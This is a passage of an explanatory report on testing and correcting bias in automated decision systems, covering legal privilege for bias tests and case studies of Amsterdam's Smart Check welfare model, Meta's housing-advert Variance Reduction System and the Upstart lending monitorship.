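### Does testing for bias protect a firm?

A firm that tests its model and finds an impact ratio of 0.64 may be able to fix the problem, but it has also created a document that could help someone sue it. Many firms therefore test under attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court.

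This has worked for Workday so far. In May 2026 Beeler refused to order the company to hand over its bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she did so because Workday had represented that its lawyers curated the data and that the overall purpose was legal advice, not business use, and because it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived privilege by relying on a fact sheet that said it tests for bias. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to waive it.

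Legal privilege makes firms less afraid to look for bias, but it can also discourage them from using what they find. Engineers need the test results to fix a model, but the more a firm uses its tests for ordinary product development, the harder it is to claim that the tests were done to get legal advice. Sharing data with a regulator may also weaken the claim.

A firm that keeps its test results secret also can't easily use them in its defence. This is a disadvantage under California's employment rules, which treat anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case, along with the quality of the testing, its results and the employer's response. An employer that found a disparity and switched to a fairer model would have useful evidence to show a court, while one that did nothing about the disparity would be better off keeping the results secret.

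Federal policy now gives firms less reason to test for bias. The EEOC is unlikely to ask for the results, and a firm that changes its model to help one group may worry about being accused of intentional discrimination. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workers. Beeler ordered Workday to produce its own such reports because the company uses the same AI tools as its customers and the figures could show what it knew about possible disparities.

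But a firm can still face legal claims after enforcement policy changes. The proposed Workday classes cover six years of applications, so a firm that stops testing now may later have to defend today's decisions without knowing how its model treated applicants. Colorado's 2024 act would have given firms a clearer reason to test by presuming that those that met its requirements had taken reasonable care. SB 26-189 dropped both that presumption and the duty to assess, so a Colorado employer can choose whether to calculate its impact ratio.

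## What happened when bias controls were tried in live systems?

Developers who report that a method reduced bias have usually tested it on past records with known outcomes. In a live system, new applicants may differ from the people in those records, someone has to set the cut-off, and staff decide what to do with each result. A method that closes a gap in the records can therefore fail to close it in use, or create a new one.

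In health care, research up to late 2022 includes almost no tests in live systems. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies that tried to reduce bias in clinical algorithms, most of which focused on race or ethnicity. Thirty of the 35, or 86%, reported that their method worked (the abstract gives 85%), three reported failure and two found no effect. But all 35 analysed past records, and none evaluated its method in a real clinical setting.

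Each study's researchers also decided for themselves what "worked" meant. The studies shared no threshold for success, and none asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction in bias would matter to them. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that researchers publish their failures less often. The sorting of the studies is also rough. In one of the two "no effect" studies, by Obermeyer and colleagues, changing what the algorithm predicted sharply reduced the bias. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, a review of models built on health records, reports a similarly high success rate, with 12 of 15 studies that tried to reduce bias reporting better performance afterwards.

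Outside medicine, three systems have enough public documentation to trace what happened when bias controls were tried: a Dutch city's welfare screening, Meta's housing adverts and the lending platform Upstart.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government, a public agency rather than a company, opened its records to a degree that few companies would. In January 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents of a model the city was building to check welfare applications, and the city handed them over at once. The main account of the newsroom's findings is its own *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a Pulitzer Center feature from the same investigation, adds interviews with the people involved.

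When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. By the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

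The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type whose predictions staff can trace back to the inputs. Its 15 inputs included past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from the judgements of staff who may have been biased, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. The training cases also differed sharply from ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's existing process flagged only about 7% of people.

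#### Choosing what to equalise

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. The false positive rate is the same number divided by only those in the group who did nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
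| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so the model disadvantaged Dutch people on that measure, but it disadvantaged everyone else on the other three. The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that each group should bear an equal share of that harm.

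This choice has a drawback that is missing from the city's argument. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data had applications that deserved a closer look, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was blameless and could be flagged by mistake. If the city had lowered that group's false positive share to 13.7%, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant.

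#### From stored data to real applicants

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

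The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way. They were biased in the opposite direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training records by nationality. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real problems and more to those without. On the earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The team did not try to correct anything else, so the bias against men remained. Parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and their disadvantage grew. The city later said that it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

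The results still seemed good enough to proceed. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also wrote that an enforcement officer would check every flag, other staff would investigate and decide, and all of them would have training and instructions on automation bias.

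In mid-2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model, earlier applications | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Men | Men | Women |
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also failed at its main task, as it sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and those investigations were barely more likely than the caseworkers' to find a problem.

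A low cut-off explains some of this. A model trained on data where half the cases are suspicious tends to score ordinary applicants too high, and the city could have raised the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports points out that the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may account for part of women's 22% higher risk of being wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, which includes zero. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the interval would be 1.1 to 9.9 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A pilot this size could detect a large bias but not reliably rule out a moderate one.

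It is also unclear how well the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center feature describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register entry may reconcile these accounts, since an officer who checks the model's flags reviews its work without independently screening the same applications. If so, the comparison with caseworkers relies on different applicants from an earlier period.

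#### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not be certain the model didn't discriminate. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

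People close to the project disagree about what it showed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment for smaller groups such as migrant women. He thinks it is wrong to judge people's future behaviour by what other people did in the past. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates asked the city to drop the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent and that screening everyone was disproportionate.

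Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, argues that stopping was also a decision, because it sent applicants back to a process the city's analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

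Berkers and Chen are right about the double standard, but that doesn't justify using this model. Smart Check increased the number of investigations without finding problems much more often, so even a version that treated every group equally would have offered applicants little. Its poor accuracy is a better reason for stopping than the bias figures, which came from a small sample. The reweighting failed, but the pilot succeeded as a safeguard because the city was measuring wrongful flags by group and acted on the results within months.

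#### The audit by remote access

European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead wrote tests, which city staff ran on the real data before sending back totals. The newsroom believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. The totals covered eight ways of dividing applicants by sex, age, citizenship or parenthood, for the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, and for the model before and after reweighting.

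The totals were enough to reveal the disadvantage to parents that the city had missed. But the journalists had to trust that the city ran their code honestly. They saw no sign that it hadn't, and the numbers largely agreed with internal reports. The city also could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some of its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Audit trails usually focus on individual decisions, but an auditor also needs a record of how the developer built and tested the model.

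### Meta's housing adverts

Meta's system is much larger and corrects bias continuously instead of once. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company for discrimination in how Facebook delivered housing adverts. Under the settlement, described in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, gave up a tool for targeting housing adverts and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System.

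An advertiser can choose a neutral audience and still reach a skewed one, because Meta's algorithms decide who in that audience sees the advert. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how this happens. Each time a user has space for an advert, Meta runs an auction and scores the competing adverts:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

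If Meta's model predicts that women are more likely to click on an advert, women will see it more often. The Variance Reduction System counteracts this by regularly comparing the people who have seen the advert with the people who could have, then raising or lowering later bids to narrow the difference. The part that chooses the adjustment uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the difference, but doesn't receive the user's sex or race.

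To measure the gap, Meta needs to know users' sex and race. It relies on users to state their sex. It estimates race from surname and area, as the lenders do, using a probability threshold of 50%, and adds random noise to protect privacy.

#### The targets and the reviewer's figures

The settlement measures the gap in impressions, meaning the number of times an advert appears on someone's screen. Each group's expected share comes from all the adverts that the eligible audience saw over the previous 30 days. Then:

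variance = ½ × sum over groups of |expected share − actual share|

If men and women should each get 50% of impressions, but men get 40% and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. This is the share of impressions Meta would have to move from women to men to match the expected shares. Meta agreed to keep the variance at or below 10% for a minimum percentage of housing adverts, and at or below 5% for a smaller percentage.

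The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024 and gives these figures for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Variance | Required share of adverts | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
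| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met every target for adverts with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse calculated exactly the same percentages as Meta, but this offers limited reassurance because it started from totals for each advert that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also used artificial data to test how Meta samples users and does the calculation. It found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for estimating race, but judged the threshold reasonable because regulators and researchers commonly use it.

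A more basic limitation is that the reviewer's figures don't show how many adverts would have met the targets without the system. They can establish that Meta complied, but not that the system reduced bias.

#### An independent test

Imana and colleagues ran the same adverts with and without the system, a comparison that had been missing. Meta's rules require housing adverts to be labelled, so the researchers used adverts for other products, such as hair care, golf, college courses and insurance, and labelled one copy of each as housing. They ran 36 pairs, half to study sex and half to study race. Each advert had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours, and the two copies in each pair went to separate audiences drawn from North Carolina voter records.

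The system changed who saw the adverts. In all 18 race tests, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 it fell below 5%. There was less variance by sex to correct, since 15 of 18 adverts were below 5% even without the system.

These figures probably make the system look somewhat better than it is. The researchers couldn't see the expected shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average results of the adverts that ran with the system, and adverts' results tend to be close to their own average. But the results for a hair product advert don't depend on this estimate. Black users received 60–65% of its impressions without the system and 43–44% with it.

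With the system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of the six tests of the hair product advert, both groups compared saw it less. Researchers call this levelling down, which means narrowing the gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

#### What the measure leaves out

The settlement counts impressions instead of people. If 100 men each see an advert once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal impressions and the variance can be zero.

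Meta's compliance target also gives every advert the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political adverts on Meta, as a stand-in for housing adverts, and found that the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. Meta only has to bring 81% of larger adverts under the 10% limit for race, so it could in theory comply while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers don't show that Meta does this. They recommend setting separate targets for small and large adverts, and measuring how many people in each group see an advert.

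The targets also don't cover the cost to advertisers or whether anyone who saw an advert found a home. The researchers tested an alternative that splits an advertiser's budget, and report that it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The loss of reach therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system beyond housing, and has since voluntarily applied it to job and credit adverts. However, when Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advert as employment or credit, Black users received 55–60% of impressions, much closer to the result with no correction. The test used one advert, with three repetitions for each label. But Meta has no agreed targets for these categories, and an employer that advertises jobs on Facebook shouldn't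 assume that its adverts get the same correction as housing adverts.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online platform that partner banks use to approve and price consumer loans. Its models use unusual inputs, including borrowers' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using education penalised people who had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the finding, but that December it made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model.

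The monitor looked for inputs that acted as close proxies for protected attributes and found no strong evidence of any. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that didn't seem to be why they helped predict repayment. The monitor couldn't test whether several inputs combined into a proxy inside the model.

The monitor found a disparity in approval rates. It compared each group's rate with that of a reference group, using an impact ratio of 0.90 as its threshold, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2021 and was still below it a year later. No other group the monitor tested fell below the threshold. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the problem was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores".

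The monitor then searched for a less discriminatory alternative. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of its four reports, identifies a model that would probably have met Upstart's business needs with a smaller disparity for Black applicants. Upstart had replaced the version being studied by the time the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended repeating the search on newer models instead of adopting an outdated one. No borrower received a decision from the alternative.

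#### How much accuracy is too much to lose?

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including criteria for searching for alternatives. The exception was the test for deciding whether an alternative performs well enough.

A lending model's future accuracy in predicting repayment is uncertain, so the monitor used a range. Suppose a lender's current model has a measured accuracy of 80%, and its accuracy on future loans is likely to be between 79.5% and 80.5%. An alternative model at 79.7% would pass the monitor's test because it falls within that range, but it would fail a rule requiring it to match the current model's measured accuracy.

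Upstart said the monitor's approach would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models. It proposed an alternative that it said could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate that claim. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), rejects Upstart's technical arguments but concedes that a court could side with Upstart. It warns that if an alternative must exactly equal the current model, lenders "may rarely if ever" adopt one.

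Upstart has a point, because a lender that repeatedly chose models near the bottom of the range would probably lose accuracy over time. But the monitor's warning, which Black and colleagues share, matters more in practice, because the current model is usually the one that scored best on the lender's chosen measure.

The monitorship shows that outsiders can examine a commercial lending model in detail when the company cooperates. It provides no evidence that searching for alternatives reduced a disparity among real borrowers.

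### Comparing the three cases

| | Smart Check | Variance Reduction System | Upstart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Caseworkers' earlier screening | Same advert without the system | Upstart's existing model |
| Intervention | Reweighted training data | Continuous changes to bids | Search for an alternative model |
| Measure | False positive share | Gap between expected and actual impressions | Ratio of approval rates |
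| Evaluator | The city, then journalists | A reviewer Meta pays, then academics | A monitor chosen by agreement with critics |
| Duration | About three months | 20 months of reviewer's figures, plus 24-hour tests | Just over three years |
| Result in use | Bias changed direction | Racial gap shrank and reach fell | Alternative never used |

Meta's correction held up better than Amsterdam's partly because its goal was easier to meet. Meta can count impressions by estimated group while an advert is running and adjust the next bid, without needing to know whether anyone deserved to see the advert. Amsterdam wanted to equalise error rates, but it could identify an error only after an investigation, so it set the weights in advance using old cases. Any deployer that aims for equal error rates has the same problem and may be correcting a past bias that differs from the current one.

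Reviewers rarely had both independence and access. Guidehouse depended on Meta for both its data and its fee. Imana and colleagues were independent but had to guess the benchmark. The Upstart monitor had more access, and critics of the company were parties to the agreement, but the monitor couldn't make Upstart adopt a model.

The baseline matters just as much. Upstart has said that its model is more inclusive than banks' traditional methods, but comparing one Upstart model with another can't test that claim. Amsterdam measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, and without those figures nobody would know that stopping the pilot brought back a different bias.

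None of the three systems screened job applicants, and the closest evidence on hiring is the discouraging test of adverts with an employment label. An employer could get better evidence than these cases provide by randomly assigning incoming applications to its existing process or the corrected model. Recruiters who don't know which process handled an application could then assess a random sample from each, including rejected applicants. Amsterdam's investigators re-examined only the applications that the model had flagged before the pilot, so they could count the people it wrongly flagged but not the problems it missed.
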